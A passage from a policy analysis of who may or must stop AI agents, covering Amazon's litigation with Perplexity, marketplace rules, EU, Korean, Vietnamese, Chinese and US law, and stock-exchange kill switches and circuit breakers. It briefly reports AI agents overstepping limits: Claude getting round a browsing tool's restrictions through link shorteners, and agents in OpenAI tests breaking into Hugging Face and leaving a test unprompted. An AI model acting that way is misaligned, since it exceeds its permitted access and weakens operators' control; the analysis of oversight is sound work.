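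The court also was not persuaded by Amazon's evidence of harm. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, an argument the court considered weak and abstract, and the court found the security concerns unconvincing, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court as writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

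Here the shopper is the deployer, who gives the agent its task and account. The court treated the shopper as the one gaining access, but Perplexity has the more powerful switch. The Assistant can't act without instructions from Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity could stop every Comet purchase on Amazon at once. Without Perplexity's help, Amazon has to act against shoppers one account at a time or learn to tell the Assistant's activity from the ordinary browsing it resembles.

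The court assessed only Amazon's chances under two anti-hacking laws, on the evidence so far, and left open claims based on contract or tort (the law of civil wrongs). Cooley points out that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. If the café chain's agent runs on a server and sends its orders straight to the marketplace, the marketplace would probably have a stronger case than Amazon did for telling the chain to stay out.

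Amazon had also asked for an order to make Perplexity stop. Whether Amazon may block agents itself is a separate question, and the ruling did not require it to let them in. The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Ten days later Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from it. Shoppers who sent Muse to the site saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had agreed to.

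On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity in the original case, which had gone back to the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If that statement concerned how those servers communicate with Amazon's, the accusation bears on the fact that decided the appeal.

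### A platform's rules and its rivals

Amazon has been adding a right to refuse agents to its terms. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, the customer terms require agents to identify themselves in each web request. They forbid agents to imitate human behaviour or get around the puzzles that websites use to detect bots, and they allow Amazon to limit or block agents by technical or other means.

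Amazon set similar rules for sellers in its *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026*, which require agents to identify themselves, follow a new Agent Policy and "cease access if Amazon requests". Amazon can therefore order a stop to an agent that runs on somebody else's server, but the seller has to carry it out. The announcement does not specify what evidence Amazon needs before it makes such a request, or what a seller must show to have its agent's access restored.

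It is also not entirely clear what counts as an agent. One seller said that the phrase "automated software" could cover ordinary programs that fetch new orders and send tracking numbers. Another asked whether a service that claims reimbursements from Amazon would count. If the definition is that broad, a request to stop a faulty agent could also stop the software that sellers use to ship orders.

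Amazon objects to Muse on both safety and commercial grounds. It says Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can't see people's passwords. Identification matters for safety because a platform that can't tell an agent from a human shopper can't stop the agent without also stopping shoppers. Amazon's complaint that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages is mainly commercial.

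Amazon has its own shopping assistants to protect. They include Rufus, which recommends products, and Buy For Me, which lets people shop across brands in Amazon's app, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI. In August 2025, Amazon added six AI-related crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to the public file listing bots that should stay away. An analyst quoted in Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) thought Amazon wanted to stop AI companies from training models on its data.

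Amazon's security concerns may still be sincere, since a company can have both a competing product and a real security problem. Its spokesperson makes a fair comparison with food delivery apps, which Amazon thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But an outsider cannot tell from the block alone whether the motive is security or competition.

It would help to treat emergency halts and exclusions as separate powers. A halt would apply to a particular agent because of something it had done, and would end once the deployer had fixed the problem. Excluding every agent of a certain kind is a business decision, even when the operator cites safety, and the operator should have to defend it as one. Amazon's block on Muse looks more like an exclusion, since Amazon's reported objections are to how Muse works in general rather than to a harmful purchase.

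### When every agent looks normal

In the marketplace example so far, somebody could find the fault by looking at one pair of agents. But some harms come from many agents acting together, and each company's monitoring may show nothing wrong.

Suppose 300 café companies buy cups on the marketplace through agents, and each normally orders 40 cartons a week, or 12,000 in total. The cup makers can produce 15,000 a week. After a news report about a possible shortage of paperboard, each agent raises its order to 60 cartons as a precaution. Each company's alarm goes off only if an order is more than double the usual amount, so none do. But the total is now 18,000, more than the makers can supply. Sellers' agents raise their prices, and the buyers' agents treat the higher prices as further evidence of a shortage. Cafés that order by hand find no cups left.

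No agent in this example is faulty, and halting one would remove only 60 of the 18,000 cartons. If the agents run on several companies' models, each provider handles only some of the orders, mixed in with many unrelated requests. The marketplace can see the total, though at first that total may look like a good week for sales. It could also bring orders back to 15,000 without stopping anyone, by temporarily limiting each buyer to 50 cartons. Stock exchanges have a comparable power to pause trading for everyone at once. But if the buyers are spread over several marketplaces, no single operator can see the total.

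Reid and colleagues expect harms across whole populations of agents to appear mainly in open environments. They warn that such populations could take over shared infrastructure or gain collective abilities that no single agent has and nobody approved. In an early example, agents in OpenAI's tests exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Perez, or about 60 per agent. If each agent had belonged to a different firm, each firm might have seen only a few dozen messages from its own agent and no sign of the other thousand agents. OpenAI could examine all the agents and still took weeks to understand what they were doing.

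### What shared rules can supply

Companies can close part of this gap by agreeing on rules before their agents meet, as in the federated settings that Reid and colleagues describe. The cup marketplace's rules could provide for common identities, rate limits and suspension. They could also define "accepted" and "confirmed", and require each order to carry a number so that an order sent repeatedly counts only once. That would have prevented the original fault. The rules could also let the operator compare activity across all the agents and impose a temporary limit, even when each deployer's own records look fine.

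In return, each member gives up the ability to control the whole system alone. Reid and colleagues also warn that new failures arise because the members' interests differ. For example, the seller may want orders to continue when the chain wants them to stop. A marketplace that writes the rules may favour itself, which is roughly what Perplexity accuses Amazon of doing.

Their analysis also leaves out cases in which the people responsible for an agent break the agreed rules. That is reasonable for a study of how agents interact, but an operator most needs its own switch in those cases. If the seller ignores a suspension notice, the marketplace must be able to refuse messages from the seller's agent without the seller's help. The rules also bind only those who accept them, so they would not cover the cup maker or, unless it joined, the wholesaler.

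On the open web, nobody can bring the parties together. There is no list of everyone whose agents are active, no contract they have all signed and no operator who can expel them. If the chain's agent buys directly from sellers' websites, no seller can require the others to refuse it, and a seller that notices a problem may not know whom to call. Reid and colleagues say what governance exists there is polycentric, meaning it comes from several separate centres.

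Reid and colleagues consider two ways for a company to deploy agents in the open. It can lock down what an agent may do, or it can let a general-purpose agent operate under whatever polycentric governance exists. Locking down the agent seems more dependable, because the company can do it alone. For example, it could allow the cup-buying agent to deal with only five known sellers. But this gives up much of the benefit of searching the whole web, and it doesn't restrict agents that other people deploy. They acknowledge that some gaps are beyond both individual organisations and voluntary coalitions, so those gaps will remain unless public authorities close them.

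### When the halt causes a second incident

One objection to giving any of the three a switch is that using it may do as much damage as the agent. Suppose the café chain no longer has anyone who orders supplies by hand. If the marketplace blocks the chain's account at 10:05, the surplus of cups stops growing, but the branches may run out of milk by the afternoon. If a model provider halts the agent, it could cause the same trouble at thousands of companies at once. The objection grows stronger as companies hand more work over to agents, and everyone will be more reluctant to use a switch.

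A deployer or platform operator can narrow an agent's access in steps instead of stopping it all at once, and leave the useful part of its work running for as long as that is safe. For the cup orders, the steps might look like this.

| Step | What the agent can still do | The cost of staying there |
|---|---|---|
| A limit of 80 cartons a day | All its usual work | Smaller mistakes continue every day |
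| A person approves each order | Compare sellers and prepare orders | Branches wait when nobody is available |
| Viewing and cancelling only | Find and cancel unwanted orders | Someone has to buy supplies another way |
| No access | Nothing on the marketplace | Someone has to cancel the remaining orders by hand |

The first step would have limited the original fault even if no one had noticed it. At 40 cartons an order, the marketplace would have accepted two orders and refused the third, four minutes after the first. The third step is useful because it stops new purchases but keeps the quickest way to cancel existing ones.

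The steps have to exist before the emergency. A marketplace that offers only full access or none can't limit an agent to viewing and cancelling, and a deployer that gave its agent one all-purpose password can't withdraw just the right to buy. The model provider is less able to narrow access because it usually controls the model's answers, not the accounts the agent uses. The chain also needs a fallback for the later steps, even if it is only a list of suppliers and someone who knows how to use it. Perez also calls for fallbacks that don't depend on AI.

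Narrowing an agent's access is the wrong response to some agents: Hugging Face had no reason to let the intruders keep any access while it investigated. Narrowing also works poorly if the limit is only an instruction to the agent, since Claude got round the limits of its browsing tool by using link-shortening services. The service that receives the agent's requests has to enforce each limit itself.

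Companies can also use narrowing to avoid a halt. The packaging seller might accept a generous daily limit and keep selling cups nobody wants, and the marketplace might agree because it earns a commission on each sale. The operator could guard against this by deciding in advance how long each step may last and what would trigger the next one.

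## What does the law now say about who may or must stop an agent?

A marketplace's rules bind only the firms that join it. Legislation can bind the rest, but few AI laws deal with stopping a system that is already running. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed provisions, but its requirements to stop a system won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Officials in Korea and Vietnam can already demand that a system be stopped in certain emergencies. No AI law in the United States gives an official that power.

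### What the EU's AI Act requires, and when

The Act's stopping duties apply to "high-risk" AI, which roughly means AI that serves as a safety part in products such as lifts and medical devices, and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. The Act calls the company that sells such a system under its own name the "provider". "System provider" is a clearer name, because the company may have trained the underlying model or may rent it from someone else.

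| Who | What the Act requires or allows | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| System provider | Build in a way for the deployer's staff to stop the system (Article 14) | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| System provider | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the Act (Article 20) | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer | Suspend use of a system that may be dangerous (Article 26) | December 2027 or August 2028 |
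| National authority or the EU's AI Office | Order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system (Articles 79 to 83) | August 2026 |
| European Commission | Require a model provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model (Article 93) | August 2026 |

The built-in stop must be a "'stop' button or a similar procedure", according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act. It must halt the system in a safe state, a term the Act does not define. The deployer chooses the people who oversee the system and, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, must make sure they have the training and authority they need. The deployer must also stop using the system, at least temporarily, if it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions.

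In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of these duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2, 2028 for products, largely because technical standards and national supervision were running late. Most high-risk systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. It isn't clear how this exemption will apply to an agent whose model the provider replaces every few months.

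The powers of market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products on sale are safe, have applied since August 2, 2026, the general starting date in the amended *Article 113*. If an authority finds that an AI system presents a risk and breaks the Act, it can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't, the authority can ban or restrict the system. It can also act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, or one that lacks the required paperwork.

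These powers currently apply to few systems, because the EU also postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The Act's preamble, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, extends the procedure to prohibited systems and to those that break transparency rules. An authority could therefore act today against an app designed to make realistic nude images of real people without their consent, because the EU has banned such apps since December 2. It probably could not order a recall of a faulty hiring agent unless the agent also broke a rule already in force.

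The July amendment also split supervision between two levels. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, alone now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and AI that forms part of the largest online platforms. National authorities still supervise most other systems. Suppose the café chain bought its ordering agent from the company that trained the model, while the packaging seller bought one from a software firm that rents a model. A different regulator would then supervise each of the agents behind the faulty orders. A national authority that suspects a breach in the AI Office's area can ask the office to act, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will. Once the office has ordered a correction, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover until the company complies.

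Neither regulator would have much to enforce here, because buying cups is not a high-risk purpose. Even in 2028, the Act would not require the chain to suspend its agent.

The Commission has power over general-purpose models whatever a deployer uses them for. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* says the Commission may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold talks with the provider, and the Commission may accept binding commitments to reduce a serious risk instead. The Commission could use this power on a model that many agents run on, but every customer would lose the model, as with Fable 5.

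### Why no EU authority can press the stop button

An EU authority can order a company to disable an AI system, but it has no right to use the system's built-in stop itself. This is probably because the Act grew out of product safety law. *Article 79* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that the Act borrows its definition of a risky AI system from the general rules on a "product presenting a risk". Those rules mainly cover what companies may sell. An inspector can make a manufacturer recall a dangerous toaster, but does not unplug the ones in people's homes. The stop button is likewise a product feature meant for the user.

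Perez finds that the two parts of the Act barely connect. A provider's technical documents must describe human oversight measures, and an authority can restrict a system whose documents are missing. But no article lets the authority operate the stop that those documents describe. The closest it can come to stopping a running system is a recall, which the Act defines to include "disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have.

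There is a case for having companies rather than officials stop agents, since a deployer knows more than officials do about what its agent is for. But somebody should then have to coordinate the companies, and the Act doesn't assign that job to anyone.

The law does specify whom companies must tell, and in what order. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the system provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The system provider must report to the authority within 15 days, within ten if someone has died, or within two for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that corrects or recalls a system must also tell the distributors and, where relevant, the deployers.

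None of these rules specifies which company should stop its part first or requires anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. These gaps do little harm with toasters, since each owner can unplug one without affecting the others. The order matters with agents because, for instance, halting the seller's model first would only delay the faulty cup orders.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korean law comes closer to an emergency stop order. Article 60 of the 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The request can go to a developer, a user or a service provider, who must comply unless they have good cause not to.

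But the Act does not require anyone to build the shutdown function. The science minister may only recommend it, so an agency could ask for a shutdown that the company has no ready way to carry out. The Act also does not specify which agency should act or which company it should approach. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, mentions the emergency shutdown only once, to fund research into how it might work. It lets the minister order a company to stop violating its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

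Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities more clearly than any other national law Perez examined. Under Article 12, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authority. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help repair the system. The authority can also require a suspension when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail first.

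Vietnamese officials have a broader power over systems that were running before the law took effect. They can suspend or end a system's operation if they decide it risks causing serious harm, even without an incident. This power applies during a transition period that lasts until March 2027, or September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. After that, officials will apparently have to wait for a serious incident.

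Chinese law mainly regulates services and what they publish. The 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it. Regulators can order a provider to suspend the whole service, but normally only after warnings, unless the circumstances are serious. The 2026 measures on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and store the relevant records. Perez found no other law in force that specifies what a company must preserve when it stops a system. An agent that buys cups would probably not count as a human-like service, though.

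These laws would have applied differently to the break-in at Hugging Face. A Korean agency could have requested a shutdown only if the attack endangered people's lives or bodies. Vietnamese officials could have required a suspension if they regarded the break-in as a serious incident. The Chinese measures probably would not have applied, because OpenAI was running an internal test and not offering a service to the public. In all three countries, officials would first have had to find out whose agents had broken in.

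### The United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409 on June 2, 2026, ten days before the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order directs officials to design a voluntary scheme that would give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before their developers share them with other trusted partners. The order provides no power to halt a model, and the section on the scheme states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

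The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use agents to obtain data unlawfully. This may deter some misuse of agents, but prosecution normally begins after the damage is done.

At state level, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority with jurisdiction, such as a police force, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a general limit of 72 hours and has the same 24-hour rule for emergencies. Developers report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

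Reportable incidents include a model using deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But the definition excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to bring about. Lawyers could argue over whether OpenAI's July tests fall under that exception, since the tests were meant to make agents hack, not deceive OpenAI.

Neither law specifies what officials should do after receiving a report or lets them halt the model. Both exempt the reports from public records laws and provide only for annual summaries. A marketplace that could suspend a faulty agent's account may therefore never hear about the incident.

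California requires a licensee to stop using a generative AI system if it has removed the system's labelling feature. The state's AI Transparency Act, in effect since August 2026, requires some providers to build in a disclosure that marks content as AI-made. If a provider learns that a licensee has removed this feature, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours and the licensee must stop using the system, though others can keep using it. Government lawyers can sue a licensee that doesn't stop.

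### What forty sets of rules add up to

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and other sets of rules for AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, the two Korean laws, the two Chinese measures and the Vietnamese law. The requirements in the AI Act, Korea's 2020 law and Vietnam's law cover systems in operation. The others mostly deal with suspending a service, ending a licence or blocking the spread of content.

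Such requirements are a little more common than the figure of seven out of 40 suggests. Thirteen of the 40 are state laws on companion chatbots, which all deal with much the same problem, and nine are technical standards or company policies, which mostly have no legal force. Without those two groups, the figure is seven out of 18.

However, the count of three overstates what the law does today. It includes the AI Act because the Act requires a built-in stop and obliges deployers to suspend use, but the EU has postponed both requirements. For now, only the Korean and Vietnamese provisions apply to a running system, apart from the EU's slower power to order a recall.

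### Companies that judge their own triggers

One of Perez's main criticisms is that these laws often let a company decide whether the conditions for a stop have been met. Under the AI Act, a deployer that has "reason to consider" that a system presents a risk must suspend it. The deployer must monitor for such risks using the provider's instructions, and it has no independent way to examine the model. China's 2026 measures likewise apply once the provider "discovers" a major security threat.

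This danger arose in OpenAI's tests, where on-call staff looked at an alert on June 27 and advised that the agents could keep running. If the company alone judged whether the trigger had been met, that advice would have settled the matter unless somebody outside the company found out. The packaging seller, which expects to profit from the faulty orders, would have even less reason to look for a fault.

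Perez identifies only two risk triggers that do not depend on the company's own judgement: imminent harm to life or body in Korea, and the risk of serious harm in Vietnam's transition period. That count seems slightly low, because Article 82 of the AI Act lets an authority act on its own finding that a high-risk system is dangerous, even if the system complies with every rule. But the authority must evaluate the system first, so the power is of little use in an emergency.

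Although a deployer judges for itself whether it has reason to suspend its system, an authority or court could later decide that it did and punish it for carrying on. The risk of punishment gives careful companies a reason to act early. It works less well against a company that expects nobody to see its records, and it cannot force a stop while the harm is happening.

### Power to order, but no switch

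Perez's other main criticism is that the law does little to connect the authority to stop an agent with the ability to do so, which different parties usually hold. The laws in force also do not expressly cover the servers that run an agent's program and model, the chips in those servers or their power supply.

The AI Act can move a duty away from the company that holds the off switch. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes the provider. The original provider, which may still run the model, must then cooperate with the new one and give it technical access. These obligations mainly concern proving that the system meets the Act's requirements, and they do not include helping to stop the system.

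Regulators don't need their own switches if they can order a company to use one, as Perez accepts. But such an order works only if a company has kept a working switch and officials know which company has it. Korean law allows such orders but doesn't require companies to have a switch. The AI Act will eventually require high-risk systems to have one, but it leaves the deployer's staff to decide when to use it.

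### What older laws can already do

A survey of AI laws will miss powers that exist under other laws, and Perez deliberately left out laws on established activities such as driving. Texas, for example, can suspend the authorisation of a self-driving vehicle that is unsafe to operate. In 2019, US officials used aviation law to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automated flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes. Neither case required an AI law, because a specialist regulator could already stop unsafe vehicles or aircraft.

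Courts can also stop a system under general law. In Perez's study of AI incidents, courts were responsible for 41 of the 241 stops, 28 under public law and 13 under private law. In 2020, for instance, an Italian court found that the delivery company Deliveroo's algorithm for ranking riders was discriminatory and had to change. But courts stopped only about 3% of all the systems in the study, and they sometimes refused requests to stop one. Wisconsin's highest court let judges keep using COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, in sentencing, subject to some cautions.

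In the Deliveroo and COMPAS cases, a known organisation used one system over a long period, which gave people time to gather evidence and go to court. Legal action is much harder with agents. During the break-in, Hugging Face had nobody to name in a request to a court. Computer-crime laws also usually require someone to have intended the unauthorised access, and that person may be hard to find when agents leave a test on their own. Amazon knew whom to sue over Comet, but it needed four months to get an order, which never took effect.

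Judges can issue emergency orders much faster than that, sometimes within hours. But an order to the café chain would not cancel the wholesaler's bookings unless it also covered the wholesaler.

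## What do stock exchanges show about halting every participant at once?

Rival firms' algorithms trade on stock exchanges in fractions of a second, and a faulty one can lose millions of dollars a minute, so an emergency court order that takes a few hours would be far too slow. Exchanges and regulators have therefore decided in advance who may stop whom, at what threshold and for how long, and how trading resumes. Most of these algorithms are conventional programs, not AI agents, but they raise a similar problem because no firm controls the others' programs and a halt may have to reach all of them. In Reid and colleagues' terms, an exchange is a federated setting.

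### Who may stop trading, and without whose consent

An order on an exchange is an offer to buy or sell. It waits in the order book until somebody accepts it or the sender cancels it, so a firm whose algorithm goes wrong can still withdraw any orders nobody has accepted. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to do this immediately on every exchange they use, an ability it calls "kill functionality". The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm, and the trader, desk or client, behind each order. Without those records, it could cancel all its waiting orders but not just those from one faulty algorithm.

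According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's securities regulator, the firm can use several switches, with procedures for using them, instead of one button for all its systems, as long as a single decision is enough to withdraw all its orders or any part of them. The requirement covers the firm's orders whatever program produced them, so it would presumably apply to an AI agent that traded shares for the firm.

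Most investors reach an exchange through a broker, which has its own off switch. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires brokers to reject orders that exceed a customer's credit limit, fall outside set limits on price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The check for duplicates would probably have caught the café chain's repeated orders for cups. The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot insist on checking its own orders. The broker may delegate some regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker, but it remains responsible for them. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies the rule even to brokers whose customers send orders straight to the exchange.

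Under the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/584, an exchange must be able to suspend a member without the member's agreement, either on its own initiative or when the regulator asks. The member can also request a suspension, as can the firm that guarantees its trades. The exchange must also be able to cancel a member's waiting orders if the member asks because its own systems cannot do it, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or if the exchange or regulator has suspended the member. ESMA has proposed recasting this regulation with new requirements for circuit breakers, the rules that halt trading automatically, according to CMS's *ESMA's Final Reports on Order Execution Policies*.

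In the United States, section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC suspend trading in a stock for up to ten business days. To suspend all trading, the SEC must first notify the president, who can block the decision.

| Who | What they can stop | Whose consent they need |
|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | Its own waiting orders | Nobody's |
| Broker | Its customers' orders, before they reach the exchange | Nobody's |
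| Exchange | A member's access and waiting orders, or all trading in a stock on that exchange | Nobody's |
| Regulator | A member's access, through the exchange; in the US, trading in a stock everywhere | Nobody's, except the president's for a shutdown of the whole US market |

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. In July 2012 it installed new software on a system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the system's eight servers, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched that function on. The old function was supposed to stop when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005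 Knight had moved the counter it relied on and had not retested the function.

Small customer orders, 212 in all, set off the old function on August 1, and it kept buying and selling long after the orders were complete. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

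Knight had several chances to prevent this or stop it sooner. From 8:01 that morning its computers sent staff 97 emails that named the error, but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the system that sent the orders. Senior staff saw the account filling up at the opening. But Knight had no procedure for halting the system, so its technicians searched for the fault while orders kept going out. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on the old function there too. The SEC concluded that the technicians had needed "clear guidance" about when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

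Knight was both the trading firm and the broker, so it controlled the first two switches. The exchanges could see a burst of trading from Knight, but only Knight's own records showed that its customers already had their shares. A market-wide halt was no use because it takes effect only when a whole index falls, and Knight was buying some stocks while selling others. Knight's trading still affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

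Knight had a strong reason to stop quickly, since it bore the loss itself. The $12 million it agreed to pay to settle the first case under the market access rule was small compared with that loss (SEC, 2013). So a deployer with a strong motive to halt its agent may still fail if it has not decided beforehand who will do it and how. Knight had also been warned in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders, much as OpenAI fixed known flaws before it restarted its tests on July 7.

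A rule that requires limits does not guarantee effective ones. *SEC Settles Charges with Firm for Market Access Rule Violations* (Lofchie) reports that in a later case, the SEC found that a firm had set its limits "so high that it rendered them ineffective". The firm's erroneous orders disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. A marketplace that let each deployer choose its agents' limits could have the same problem.

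### Halts that nobody has to order

US exchanges use a formula to halt trading when prices fall severely, so nobody has to decide in the middle of a crash. The SEC's *Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes two sets of rules. The market-wide set is based on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. If the index falls 7% from the previous day's close, all trading in US shares stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute halt. Neither halt applies at or after 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the market closes. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

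The other set of rules limits how fast a single stock's price can move. Exchanges calculate a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For a large company the band is usually 5% either way, so a stock that has averaged $100 can trade between $95 and $105. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, exchanges pause trading in that stock for five minutes. Cheaper and smaller stocks have wider bands. Exchanges can also halt a stock to give traders time to take in important company news, according to *Guardrails for Market Volatility* by FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator.

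The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how the exchanges needed several attempts to find thresholds they were happy with. The first market-wide rules date from 1988, the year after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. They halted trading when the Dow fell by 250 points and again at 400, which at the time were falls of about 12% and 19%. As the index rose, the same point drops became smaller percentage falls, and in 1997 the exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points. That October, the first halt began after a fall of only 4.54%, a drop the market had seen on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed half an hour later, prices fell further, and the second trigger closed the market for the day.

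The exchanges decided that these had been false stops. In 1998 they switched to percentage thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%. In May 2010 the Dow fell about 9% in minutes without setting off a halt, so they lowered the thresholds to the present levels in 2012. A marketplace would have similar trouble with a fixed limit on agents' orders. A cap of 15,000 cartons a week might suit today's trade in cups but be far too low in two years.

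### Five seconds in the flash crash

That drop in May 2010 became known as the flash crash. It began in the market for E-mini futures, which follow the S&P 500 and trade on the CME, a Chicago exchange. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. a fund manager's algorithm sold about 35,000 of these contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Duffy (2010), the CME's chairman, told the US Senate that several firms then sold 1,100 contracts within about half a second and the price fell 12.75 points. At 2:45:28 the CME's computers automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds.

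According to FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee*, the pause stops a chain of automatic sales long enough for new buyers to send in orders. Many investors leave instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each of these sales can push the price down to the level that triggers the next.

When trading resumed, selling eased and the price began to recover, even though the fund manager's algorithm kept selling until 2:51. The CME had briefly halted everyone, without having to find the seller or stop its program, and other traders then brought the price back up. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery of the whole stock market that afternoon. The timing suggests the pause helped, but the CME was praising its own system, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without it. The FIA adds that far fewer orders were waiting in the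 market after the pause than before the crash.

The pause also did not directly help individual stocks, which trade on other exchanges. Their market-wide halt was still set at 10%, so they kept trading. About 14% of them fell by 10% or more from their price at 2:40, and some sold for a cent. Regulators responded in part by introducing the bands for single stocks.

### The halts of August 24, 2015

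A sharp fall in prices at the opening on August 24, 2015 tested the bands severely. The worst trouble was in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments and trade like a single stock. Two SEC economists, Gerig and Murphy (2016), found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that 302 of 1,569 such funds paused at least once. In the sample they analysed in detail, 78% of the funds that paused had their first pause within 15 minutes of the opening, even though the bands were then twice as wide as later in the day.

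Many products halted repeatedly. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 halts in 327 exchange-traded products, or about four each. The price bands were meant to slow a fall, but according to the SEC study the article describes, they also limited how fast a fund's price could recover afterward, which led to more halts. One exchange also limited how far the price could move when a fund reopened, which left many orders unfilled.

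Gerig and Murphy found that the funds that followed the S&P 500 most closely were 21 times more likely to pause than those that followed it least. That suggests most of the paused funds had nothing wrong with them. Investors were trying to get out of the whole market at once, but the bands paused funds individually. Halting agents individually could cause similar trouble when a problem affects all of them, as in the example of 300 café companies that each order a few more cups than usual.

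### Four market-wide halts in March 2020

Exchanges first used the current market-wide rule in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. The index fell 7% on four days, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
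| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group, which the exchanges and FINRA set up with advisers from large trading firms, concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. Trading stopped in all 9,000-plus stocks, and every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Prices kept falling after every halt, but their second-to-second swings soon became smaller. These results are encouraging, but the exchanges were assessing their own rule and had no similar days without a halt for comparison.

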